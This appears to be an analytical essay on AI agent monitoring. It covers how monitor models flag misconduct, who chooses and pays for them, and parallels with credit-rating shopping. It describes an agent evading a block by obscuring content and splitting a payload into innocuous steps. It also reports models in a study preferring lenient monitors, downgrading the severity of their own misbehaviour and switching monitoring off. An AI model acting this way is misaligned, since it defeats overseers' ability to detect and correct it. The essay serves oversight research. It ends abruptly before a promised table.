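# Who Chooses and Supplies the Model That Monitors an AI Agent

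## Monitor models and the decisions someone has to make about them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, editing files, sending messages or moving money. The organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for what it does is the agent's operator. A busy operator soon has far more agent activity than its staff could read. AI developers in particular have given most of the reading to a second AI model, called a monitor, which reviews an agent's activity and reports suspected misconduct. Usually the operator also picks the monitor, pays for it and adjusts it, much as a company that issues bonds pays the agency that rates them. A regulator or some other outside party could pick the monitor instead. The two arrangements need careful comparison because supplying a monitor involves several decisions, and different parties could make them.

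Using language models to monitor AI agents is a recent practice. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) described one language model reading another's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers, and flagging attempts to cheat on coding tasks. The reasoning often stated the plan outright, in phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI used a model for this work because a person cannot realistically check ten thousand lines of complex code written by a better programmer. By November 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn) described AI monitors, often built from developers' own internal models, as the main oversight of the agents those developers deploy in-house.

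### From transcript to flag

A monitor reads the transcript, the record of what an agent saw, reasoned and did during a task. For a coding agent, that can include the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the chain of thought, and every command the agent issued, along with its output. The monitor is typically a language model given a written description of what counts as misconduct and instructions to judge the transcript.

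In the simplest design, the judgement is a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, and the monitor raises a flag when the score passes a threshold that someone set in advance. A flag marks a transcript or an action as suspicious but does not establish that anything wrong took place. A person then opens the transcript and decides whether to dismiss the flag, correct the agent or shut it down. Sometimes software takes the first step without waiting for the person. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists automated safeguards and human review as the two things that monitoring can trigger. Some monitors assign a category and a severity level instead of a number, but someone still has to decide which levels reach a human.

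A monitor's verdict can depend on how much of the transcript it reads at once. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that ran into an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including obscuring suspicious content and splitting the construction of a payload into steps so small that no single one looked wrong. A monitor that scored each step separately could have passed all of them. The agent eventually switched to an approach that complied with the restriction. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a related problem with a model trained for very long tasks. Limited internal use revealed failures that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning the full run of an agent's steps, before it restored limited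 access.

Two rates describe how well a monitor does its job. The catch rate is the share of real misconduct that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags. Take an invented month in which a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain misconduct:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 398 | 9,552 | 9,950 |
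| Total | 438 | 9,562 | 10,000 |

The catch rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the false-positive rate is 398 out of 9,950, or 4%. Even at these rates, the reviewers open 438 transcripts to find 40 real cases, about one in eleven, because harmless activity is so much more common than misconduct. A higher threshold would give them fewer transcripts to review but might miss more cases.

The table also includes the 10 missed cases, which an operator would not know about. Reviewers who work through the flags learn that 40 were genuine and 398 were not, but the missed cases lie somewhere among 9,562 transcripts that nobody opened. Live traffic therefore gives a fair idea of the false alarms but almost no information about the catch rate. To estimate the catch rate, someone has to plant misconduct and measure how much of it the monitor finds. According to Tarre, OpenAI conceded that without more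 tests of this kind, it could not yet confidently measure how much its own monitor misses in open-ended real work. OpenAI did report a perfect score on one such test, in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but added that the test is easier for the monitor than real deployment in several respects.

### Before the action or after it

A monitor can read a transcript after the task ends, or it can intercept each tool call and judge it before it runs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for human overseers in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Real-time oversight halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, while slower oversight covers many tasks and leads to retraining or redesign.

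A blocking monitor scores each action before it is carried out. If an agent tries to send a payment, for example, the payment goes out only if its score stays under the threshold. Every action has to wait for its score, and every false positive holds up legitimate work. A monitor that reviews the task afterward delays nothing and can consider the whole task, including how things turned out, but it can't stop a payment that has already been sent.

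A middle course is to watch the agent while it works and stop it partway. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a version of this. When the monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

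An operator can use several protections at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate protections. Blocking interferes a little with monitoring because a blocked action never plays out. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that blocking limits what the company can learn about how its models would act if they weren't blocked.

### Six powers in one contract

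Supplying a monitor involves choosing the model, paying for it, training it, setting its threshold, deciding what it sees and deciding when to replace it. An operator that buys or builds a monitor for its own agent normally takes on all six responsibilities and may never need to consider them separately. In other cases, different parties divide them.

Suppose a bank runs an agent that pays supplier invoices. The agent matches each invoice to an order and releases the money without waiting for a clerk. The bank's regulator wants a monitor on the agent, and after some bargaining the powers over the monitor end up divided as follows.

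- The regulator chooses the model, from several that software vendors have put forward.
- The bank pays for it, through a yearly fee.
- The winning vendor trains it, on old cases of payment fraud and transcripts of misbehaving agents, and so largely settles which kinds of misconduct it can recognise.
- The bank's insurer sets the threshold. It covers the loss when a wrongful payment gets through, and it would sooner have too many flags than too few.
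- The bank decides what the monitor sees. Its servers hold the transcripts, and it passes on the invoice and the payment order but keeps back the chain of thought, which is full of customer details.
- The vendor decides when the monitor is replaced, because it retires old versions on its own schedule and moves all its customers to the next one.

Flags go to the regulator, the insurer and the bank's fraud team. Each is therefore a principal, a party the monitor works for and reports to, and each holds at least one of the powers. The vendor holds two of the powers but is not a principal.

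An invoice arrives that the bank has already paid. The agent notes the duplicate in its chain of thought, but reasons that the user wants the queue cleared by noon and pays the invoice again. The monitor sees only a valid invoice, a matching order and a payment for the right sum, so it gives the transaction 15 out of 100 and doesn't flag it. If the bank had passed on the chain of thought, the same model with the same threshold might well have given it 90. The regulator had chosen the model carefully, but its choice made no difference for this payment because the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning.

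Replacing the monitor can also undo the regulator's work. The regulator tested and approved one version, but six months later the vendor has moved the bank to the next, so the test results describe a model no longer in use. Nobody has acted in bad faith, since the bank had a decent reason to protect its customers' details and vendors routinely retire old software.

The terms for the two main arrangements cover only the power to choose. An operator-chosen monitor is one the operator selected for its own agent, regardless of who built the monitor. A designated monitor is one selected by a regulator or another party outside the operator's control. The bank in the example has a designated monitor but still controls what the monitor reads. Judging how independent a designated monitor is therefore requires checking who holds each of the other five powers.

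Responsibility can also be split within a single company. A bank's payments department might run the agent while its internal auditors set the monitor's threshold and decide on replacements. Gaube and colleagues regard this division as normal for human oversight, which they say often spans individuals, levels of a hierarchy and separate organisations, and they insist that someone explicitly allocate the tasks. That advice seems at least as apt for monitors, because people can easily overlook that someone chose a default setting.

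### Who can supply a monitor

The easiest monitor to obtain is a second copy of the agent's own model. The operator gives the copy the transcript and different instructions, and can have it running the same day. The copy is about as capable as the agent it monitors, but it also shares any blind spots the agent has.

An operator that develops models can use another of its own as the monitor, perhaps an older or smaller one, or one trained specially for the purpose. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does something similar when it reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact with monitors weaker than the models they watch, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). A bank or a hospital has no models of its own, so "in-house" usually means a rented model that its own staff have configured.

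An operator can also hire a vendor that sells monitoring as a product. The operator can't tell from the vendor's name which model reads the transcripts, since the vendor may rent one from the developer that supplies the agent's model. Buying monitoring from a rival of that developer avoids this particular overlap, but the rival then receives the transcripts, which many operators would not like.

Regulators and independent bodies, such as non-profit research institutes, could also choose or supply the monitor. So far, independent bodies have tested monitors more than they have supplied them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that assess the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, but the monitors remain OpenAI's. A regulator could run its own model, or it could name the model that operators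 must use and let others build it.

Throughout this range, who built the monitor is separate from who selected it. A bank that chooses a rival developer's model still has an operator-chosen monitor. If a regulator ordered the bank to use a monitor from the same developer as its agent, that monitor would be designated, even though the two models might be closely related.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

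In March 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. These agents are a sensitive case because they can reach some company systems, read the code and documentation behind their own safeguards, and sometimes try to alter those safeguards. OpenAI develops and operates the agents and also supplies the monitor.

The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models. In standard internal deployments, it read the full conversation: user, developer and assistant messages, chains of thought, tool calls and tool outputs. Tarre reported that it reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of completion, categorized it, rated its severity and alerted staff to suspicious cases. OpenAI said that lower delays might eventually allow checks before an action runs. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic.

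Over five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goals. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts. Many came from red-teaming, in which OpenAI's own people tried to provoke misbehaviour, and the company passed them to its Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation teams.

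These figures are hard to interpret. Even if "tens of millions" meant only ten million, a thousand moderate alerts would be one for every 10,000 trajectories. The rate could be that low because the agents seldom misbehave, because the monitor misses a lot, or because it has a high bar for "moderate", and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone. As a partial check, OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and had found other cases too. This is somewhat reassuring, but employees report only what they happen to notice, and those cases are probably easier to catch than the rest.

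The account shows what an operator can do when it holds all six powers. OpenAI chose a model it had trained and gave it the chain of thought, which an outsider might have had to negotiate for. It also set the severity levels that determine which cases reach a person. When the monitor flagged the agent that had worked around the access error, OpenAI found that its own wording in the developer prompt had encouraged the behaviour. It then changed the prompt, whereas an outside supplier could only have reported the incident. Similar incidents became less frequent after that but did not stop.

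OpenAI also uses substantial computing power for monitoring. In August 2026, it said that its newer monitoring for research and training used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

It also decides whether to replace the monitor. The March system already has a successor, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes as four layers followed by a human response. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for warning patterns in a model's internal activity. Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to a model-based reviewer. This reviewer checks the traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If the reviewer flags something,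 an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. Diario TI reported in October that OpenAI had alerts to human responders switched off for internal Codex traffic, so a flag there would not by itself notify anyone.

During reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, OpenAI tracks the monitor's flags from step to step and uses them as part of the evidence for deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Pausing a large run costs OpenAI money and delays its work, and the same company trains the monitor and decides how suspicious a transcript must look before it is flagged.

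## How choosing the monitor can lower scrutiny

An operator can weaken the scrutiny of its agent without tampering with a monitor or leaning on the people who make it. It only has to try several honest monitors and keep one that flags less than the rest. This practice is called monitor shopping, and the argument that it lowers scrutiny has four premises:

1. Flags cost the operator money and delay.
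2. The operator does not bear all the harm from misconduct that a monitor misses.
3. The operator can compare monitors before it commits to one.
4. Outsiders cannot see which monitors it rejected.

When flags burden the operator and the agent's harm falls on other people, the operator has a reason to prefer a monitor that raises few flags. It can find one by comparing several monitors. Because the rejected monitors stay hidden, nobody else can take into account how the operator made its choice.

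Flags create work for the operator. In the invented month described earlier, reviewers opened 438 transcripts. At 15 minutes each, that is about 110 hours of work, 100 of them spent on false alarms. A genuine flag can be even more disruptive if it stops a training run. But if a monitor reads transcripts after the fact and nobody has to respond, a flag causes almost no work or disruption, and the operator has little reason to look for a monitor that flags less.

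An operator can easily compare monitors by running last month's transcripts through five of them and counting the flags. But a monitor may raise few flags because it is accurate or because it misses misconduct, and the operator can't tell which unless it has planted examples of misconduct in the transcripts. An operator that is only trying to reduce false alarms could therefore end up with a monitor that misses misconduct.

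The premise about hidden rejections seems safe for now, since companies don't normally disclose which software they rejected, but the premise about harm is much more open to dispute.

### Harm to the operator and harm to others

An operator usually wants to catch a misbehaving agent, because the operator is often the victim. A coding agent that deletes a production database or leaks source code hurts the company that runs it, so a company that chose a lenient monitor for that agent would mostly be hurting itself. That may be one reason OpenAI monitors nearly all of its internal coding traffic.

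Other misconduct hurts people outside the company. A sales agent that misstates the terms of a loan harms borrowers and may raise the lender's revenue. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) opens with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. The operator bears some of this harm through lawsuits, lost customers or regulatory trouble, but only if someone discovers the misconduct and traces it to the agent.

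One monitor usually looks for both harm to the operator and harm to outsiders. Because it works from a written description of misconduct, it can be strict about sabotage and lax about misleading customers. An operator could choose that combination deliberately, or end up with it by testing only for the misconduct it feared. If monitors differed only in overall strictness, an operator would keep a strict one to protect itself, and outsiders would benefit too. Catch rates for each kind of misconduct would show how far the operator's self-interest protects outsiders.

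The objection from self-interest also assumes that the operator has a single set of interests. The team that runs an agent has deadlines to meet, while losses from fraud may come out of another department's budget. If that team picks the monitor, it may choose one that raises few alerts, against the company's interests. Letting the internal auditors choose the monitor could solve this without an outside body.

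### What bond ratings suggest

Economists have studied this kind of selection in the bond market, where an issuer can consult several rating agencies and publish only the ratings it likes. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledging "a lot of rating shopping". He added that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal but not been hired to rate it.

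Issuers can inflate published ratings by shopping for the highest one, even if every agency is honest. In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that complexity explained why the upward bias had appeared only recently, although issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s. Honest agencies tend to agree about a simple bond, so the issuer gains little by asking several. They disagree more about a complex bond, so the highest of their ratings is further above the average. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* reports evidence from corporate bonds that fits this account, with the strongest effects among complex bonds. Monitors would probably also agree more about a one-line code edit than about a task that ran for hours across dozens of files.

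Bolton and colleagues model the market for bond ratings with one or two agencies and two kinds of investor. Each bond is good or bad with equal probability. An agency posts its fee, receives an imperfect signal about the bond and proposes a rating. The issuer pays for the rating and publishes it, or declines and pays nothing. Trusting investors believe published ratings, while sophisticated investors understand the incentives and treat a missing rating as bad news. An agency loses future business if it calls a bond good against its own signal and the bond defaults, so it inflates a rating only when the fee exceeds that expected loss.

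Two honest rating agencies can leave the market worse off than one. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. They will disagree about 32% of bonds, and when they do, their opinions cancel out, so the bond is as likely to be bad as good. The issuer publishes only the favourable rating, and trusting investors conclude that the bond has an 80% chance of being good. This result requires enough trusting investors, since ratings shopping doesn't fool the others. It also requires the single agency to be honest, because two honest agencies still do better than one that inflates its ratings.

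The model carries over to monitors roughly as follows.

| Bond market | AI monitoring |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Operator |
| Rating agency | Supplier of the monitor |
| Favourable rating | Few flags |
| Trusting investor | Customer or regulator who asks only whether a monitor exists |
| Default | Misconduct that comes to light |

The comparison with credit ratings is imperfect. Reputation probably restrains monitor suppliers less than rating agencies, because missed misconduct may never surface, while a default is hard to hide. A favourable rating is valuable because investors act on it, but if no outsider relies on the monitor, the operator gains little from one that rarely raises alerts beyond less review work and fewer interruptions. The choice of monitor also affects the verdict on every later transcript, whereas an issuer shops for a rating on a single bond.

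Competition for customers could also make suppliers more lenient. *Race to the Top* (Wang and Xu, 2015) models credit rating agencies that compete for a publication fee, which a bond issuer pays only to the agency that gives the highest rating. The winner also suffers a reputation loss equal to the gap between its rating and the bond's eventual return. Rating inflation grows with the fee and with the number of competitors. A monitor vendor that lost sales because its product flagged too much would face similar pressure. It could also win sales by catching more, but mainly from operators that themselves bear the losses from what a monitor misses.

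### The most lenient of several honest monitors

Selection alone can lower the catch rate by a substantial amount. Suppose honest suppliers offer monitors whose catch rates follow a bell curve, with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About one monitor in six then catches less than 75% of misconduct. An operator that picks at random can expect 80%. If it compares five, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them falls below 75%, and if it keeps the most lenient, the expected catch rate is

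80 − (1.163 × 5) ≈ 74.2%.

On average, the lowest of five random draws from a bell curve falls 1.163 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten falls 1.539 below. The table applies the same calculation to a month with 50 cases of misconduct.

| Monitors compared | Expected catch rate of the most lenient | Expected misses out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 77.2% | 11.4 |
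| 5 | 74.2% | 12.9 |
| 10 | 72.3% | 13.8 |
| 20 | 70.7% | 14.7 |

An operator that picks the most lenient of five monitors misses nearly 30% more cases than if it picked at random, even though no supplier has done anything wrong. Each additional monitor to choose from adds fewer missed cases than the last. A wider spread in catch rates has a larger effect. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the most lenient of five would catch only about 68% of cases. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute this same effect to complexity.

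These figures apply only if the operator can identify the monitor with the lowest catch rate. In practice, the operator may see only how many flags each monitor raises, and most flags are false alarms. If the correlation between flag counts and catch rates were 0.5, the loss in catch rate would be half as large, and the monitor with the fewest flags out of five would catch about 77% of cases. If there were no correlation, choosing the monitor with the fewest flags would not increase the number of missed cases.

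The monitors also have to truly differ for the choice to lower scrutiny. On a test with 50 planted cases, a monitor that truly catches 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so chance alone could produce the spread in this example. If all five monitors were equally good, an operator that picked the lowest scorer would still get the same true catch rate. Real differences can also benefit the public, since an operator that keeps the strictest of five can expect a catch rate of about 86%.

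### When the agent picks its own monitor

An operator that lets an agent configure its own tools might also let it choose its monitor. Golchin and Wetter tested a similar setup with four models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour and measured what they call monitorability disposition, which is how often a model reports itself when a report is warranted.

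The test used 50 cases for each of three kinds of misbehaviour. For sycophancy, a maths or science problem came with a hint that might sway the answer. For reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a good score, the hint looked like leaked material. For bias, a request for advice came with stored facts about the user, including a demographic attribute such as age, and the test checked whether the model tailored its advice to that attribute. GPT-5 then read each full session and judged whether the model had misbehaved and how seriously, and these verdicts determined which cases warranted a report.

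In one set-up, the models could report to an AI monitor or a human one. In another, they could choose an AI monitor or a junior, senior or lead human monitor. The reporting tools were identical apart from the monitor's name. A report had to include the type of misbehaviour, its severity, a supporting quotation and the reason for choosing that monitor over the others. The models also had a tool for switching off each monitor.

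Golchin and Wetter varied how hard the instructions pushed the models to use the tools:

| Instruction | Reports as a share of warranted cases |
|---|---|
| Use the tools at the model's discretion | about 16% |
| Use at least one tool | about 87% |
| Use at least one tool, with the final evaluation depending on it | about 147% |

A share above 100% means that the models filed more reports than were warranted. Individual models also differed widely from the averages. When tool use became mandatory, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reporting rate rose from zero to about 22% in the two-monitor set-up, while gpt-oss-120b's was about 72%, although only 57% of cases warranted a report.

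The models' reports did not become more candid as they became more frequent. Golchin and Wetter say that models never self-reported high-severity misbehaviour, but their appendix shows that the models did report 478 cases that GPT-5 rated medium or high. The models labelled 474 of these cases low and none high. A reviewer who relied on the models' own labels would have given nearly all of these cases the lowest priority.

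When the instructions required or rewarded tool use, most models strongly favoured the AI monitor over the human one. With four monitors available, the two DeepSeek models still preferred the AI monitor, but gpt-oss-120b sent most of its calls to the junior human. Kimi K2.6 did the same for sycophancy and reward hacking. The senior human got far fewer calls than the junior, and the lead got almost none. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models seek out the least strict monitor. They also cite a 2025 finding by Taylor and colleagues that models trained to reward hack prefer lenient graders.

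That reading is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. The models said they preferred the AI monitor because it was efficient and put less burden on people. Golchin and Wetter call these reasons confabulated because the tool descriptions mentioned neither. Still, a model could infer from the names alone that a lead reviewer's time is scarcer than a junior's, and companies do send minor matters to junior staff. A better test would offer monitors with the same title but different stated catch rates. Even if the models only meant to save reviewers' time, the result is worrying because they had labelled serious cases as minor.

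In a further test, the first two calls to whichever tool a model chose first returned an error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched monitoring off in 47% of runs with two monitors, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3%. An earlier account of the study, *Do AI models want to be watched?* (Golchin, 2026), linked switching monitoring off to higher rates of misbehaviour. The later paper links it to a lower rate of self-reporting. Four models are too few to establish either link.

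These results are not evidence about how companies choose monitors, because the models had no review budget to protect and no customers to answer to. The models also chose a monitor for a single incident of their own misbehaviour, while an operator picks one in advance for ongoing use. The study is more relevant to operators that let an agent choose the monitor. Those operators can easily remove the agent's access to the monitor's settings, without needing a regulator.

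### Disclosing the rejected monitors

A regulator could require operators to disclose the monitors they tried and rejected. Bolton and colleagues consider a similar rule for bond ratings. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies under which issuers would pay before an agency began its analysis. In Bolton and colleagues' model, upfront payment removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but the issuer can still suppress a bad rating. If agencies also had to disclose every rating an issuer paid for, the market would reach the best outcome in the model. Bolton and colleagues caution that issuers and agencies could still talk informally before any official rating, and that an agency paid upfront has less reason to do careful work.

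Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, trace the problem to hidden contacts between issuers and rating agencies. In their model, investors are fully rational, and an issuer has to disclose any rating that the market knows exists. When investors can't tell whether there are other ratings, the issuer can choose which ones to publish. Investors allow for this bias, but the published ratings are still noisier measures of a project's value, which leads to worse investment decisions. In the monitor example, a regulator that knew the operator had chosen the most lenient of five monitors could expect a catch rate of 74%. If it didn't know whether the operator had compared one monitor or ten, it could only guess that the rate was between 72% and 80%.

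An operator's tests of possible monitors are even harder to trace. An operator can download an open model and test it without telling anyone, and every new prompt or threshold arguably creates a new monitor. A careful developer might try fifty prompts to find the one that catches the most misconduct, but if we only counted the monitors it tried, it would seem to be searching for a lenient one.

A more useful disclosure would report how each finalist performed on the same planted cases, with separate results for each kind of misconduct. It could also show that an operator had a good reason for its choice. For example, an operator might have rejected a monitor with an 84% catch rate and a 12% false-positive rate in favour of one with rates of 80% and 4%. In the invented month, the stricter monitor would have caught two more cases but raised about 800 more false alarms, so a regulator might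 well have rejected it too.

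## Paying for the monitor and the lesson of credit ratings

An operator keeps paying for the monitor it has chosen, which gives the supplier a reason to keep the operator happy. Bond issuers likewise pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement called issuer-pays, and investors read the ratings for free. Originally, readers paid for the ratings. John Moody sold the first securities ratings in a printed volume in 1909, according to *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024). Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Because ratings are public and defaults eventually show which ones were too generous, economists have been able to measure how much issuers' payments influence the ratings.

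### How a fee can bias a judgement without a bargain

A supplier can become lenient without anyone asking it to. Suppose a vendor sells a monitor to 200 operators and tests two versions, each on half of them. The stricter version raises twice as many flags. After a year, 92 of the 100 operators with the milder version renew, compared with 85 of those with the stricter one, so the vendor adopts the milder version for everyone. That version misses more misconduct, but the vendor's engineers may sincerely believe they have only cut false alarms.

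The model by Bolton and colleagues treats rating inflation as a deliberate choice, but accounts from inside Moody's suggest a more gradual process. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, cite testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the agency rewarded compliant analysts with promotions, bonuses and stock options. They also cite a newspaper report that Brian Clarkson quadrupled Moody's share of the market for rating residential mortgage securities by replacing nearly all the analysts in the group with people willing to apply a new, potentially laxer method. An analyst hired this way could apply the method honestly to every deal and still produce the ratings that clients wanted.

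### What happened when S&P began charging issuers

In July 1974, S&P switched from charging investors for its bond ratings to charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that S&P and Moody's gave to the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose afterward until the two no longer differed. A change in the economy or in the quality of bonds should have moved both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why the gap closed.

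Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered a bond's yield by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

The new ratings weren't necessarily worse. S&P might have been too harsh while investors were paying, and agreement with Moody's, which already charged issuers, doesn't show whether a rating was accurate. But if S&P had only been correcting for being too harsh, its ratings would probably have risen fairly broadly. They rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

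Agencies also keep judging an issuer after the first rating, as a monitor keeps judging an agent, and a downgrade is their closest equivalent to a flag. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana studied loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. The cost of a one-step downgrade on these loans varies along the rating scale. Under a $2.25 billion credit facility that Walt Disney arranged in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, while a further downgrade to A− would have cost it up to about $225,000 a year. An agency that considered only credit risk would ignore this difference. Herpfer and Maturana found that when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a 26% reduction from the average.

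The same pattern appeared within individual loans after the parties had fixed the terms, so it can't come from borrowers picking a lenient agency at the outset. It also held after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected borrowers could hardly hide their troubles. S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over their ratings of mortgage securities and renewed their commitment to quality, but the pattern stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016.

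### Side business and shared owners

Besides ratings, many rating agencies sell issuers other services, such as advice on managing risk. In 2010 India's securities regulator ordered agencies to disclose which issuers bought these services. In *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, Baghai and Becker (2018) used the disclosures to test whether the buyers got better ratings. Their data run from 2010 to 2015 and cover 7,083 firms, of which 473 bought such services at some point.

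Baghai and Becker compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same firm in the same year. An agency that sold the firm other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A− to A. The difference was about one notch among firms that were just below thresholds that matter to regulators and lenders and on which the agencies disagreed. Baghai and Becker urge caution about the one-notch figure because they selected those firms partly by their ratings. Firms that bought other services also had ratings about three notches higher than firms that didn't, even after an adjustment for industry, but most of that gap probably reflects the kind of firm that buys them, since buyers tend to be larger, more profitable and less indebted.

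The paying firms' default rate was about one percentage point higher than that of other firms with the same rating, against an average of 3.8%. If the agencies had rated these firms higher because of something good they learned while advising them, the firms should have defaulted no more often than the others.

In a 2015 draft, Baghai and Becker estimated that the average paying issuer provided only 0.05% of an agency's revenue. The agencies also kept their other services in separate subsidiaries, which was supposed to shield analysts from commercial pressure. Baghai and Becker stress that they have no evidence of anyone paying for a higher rating, and their results would also be consistent with issuers learning from the advice how to game the agency's models. They cite a small American study that found no statistical relation between fees and ratings, although its test may have been too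 weak to detect one.

An agency's owners can also have interests in its ratings. Moody's became a listed company in October 2000, and for the next decade Berkshire Hathaway and another investment firm, Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. Kedia and colleagues examined whether Moody's favoured bonds from companies that made up a sizeable part of these two owners' portfolios. Of the 9,550 new bonds in their 2015 working paper, 927 came from such companies. Relative to S&P, Moody's rated these bonds 0.467 notches higher than other bonds. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's lagged S&P by an extra 71 days on bonds from these companies. Kedia and colleagues estimated the issuer's interest savings on an average bond at about $400,000 a year.

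Kedia and colleagues found that Moody's had not favoured the same companies before it went public, which is evidence against the explanation that Berkshire picks good companies and Moody's noticed their quality before S&P did. But their earlier paper, *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, had found that Moody's became more generous to issuers in general after 2000, which makes the test less decisive. It seems stronger evidence that Moody's favoured its owners' companies over others in the same period, and favoured Berkshire's companies more than those of Davis, the smaller shareholder. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* also reports inflated ratings for Berkshire's companies, using a different statistical method.

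None of the 927 bonds in the 2015 study defaulted within two years, so nobody could check these ratings against defaults. Moody's told the Financial Times that share ownership had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings. S&P's parent company had a large long-term shareholder for much less time than Moody's did. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (2017), the published version of the study, reports only weak evidence that S&P favoured that shareholder's companies.

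### Investor-paid ratings and the defence of issuer-pays

Charging investors instead creates other biases. In an experiment that Tang, Peytcheva and Li describe in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, graduate business students rated two companies using the output of a credit rating model. Some learned that an important client of their agency would profit if the company being rated did well, and others that the client had bet against it. The students' ratings favoured the client's position, though less so when the company's other investors were sophisticated. Students are an imperfect stand-in for analysts, but the situation does occur in practice. In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, sanctioned Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, for falsely claiming not to know which way its clients had bet.

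Investors can also want inflated ratings to satisfy a regulator. American insurers must hold capital against the bonds they own, from 40 cents for every $100 in the safest category to $4.60 in the third safest. An insurer would therefore like a risky bond with a high yield to be rated safe. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that between 2013 and 2015 Egan-Jones gave better ratings to bonds with higher yields than to otherwise similar bonds, while Moody's did not. This draft paper is modest evidence, since it covers one small agency over two years, but it points to a conflict that changing who pays would not remove.

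*Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel 2020), a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that having investors pay for ratings instead of issuers replaces one conflict of interest with two. An investor about to buy a bond benefits from a cautious rating, which lowers the price, while an investor who already owns it wants the agency to be slow to downgrade it. Mandel adds that when issuers pay, the agency can publish the rating for anyone to scrutinise. He also argues that even the most discredited ratings were informative. Among the mortgage securities and collateralised debt obligations (bundles of debts) that Moody's and S&P rated in 2006, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years.

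A rating agency could raise every rating by two notches without changing how the bonds rank. A fund that may only buy bonds above a certain grade would then take on more risk than its rules intended. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010, which found that bonds with comparable ratings performed differently depending on their type. The differences were linked to how much revenue each type earned Moody's. Complex structured securities, its largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, had disproportionately high default rates.

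A monitor can have the same defect. It might rank transcripts perfectly, giving the worst ones the highest scores, but still score nearly all of them below the threshold.

### Matching the parts

The table extends the earlier comparison with bond ratings to fees, side business, ownership and readers, and adds how close each match is.

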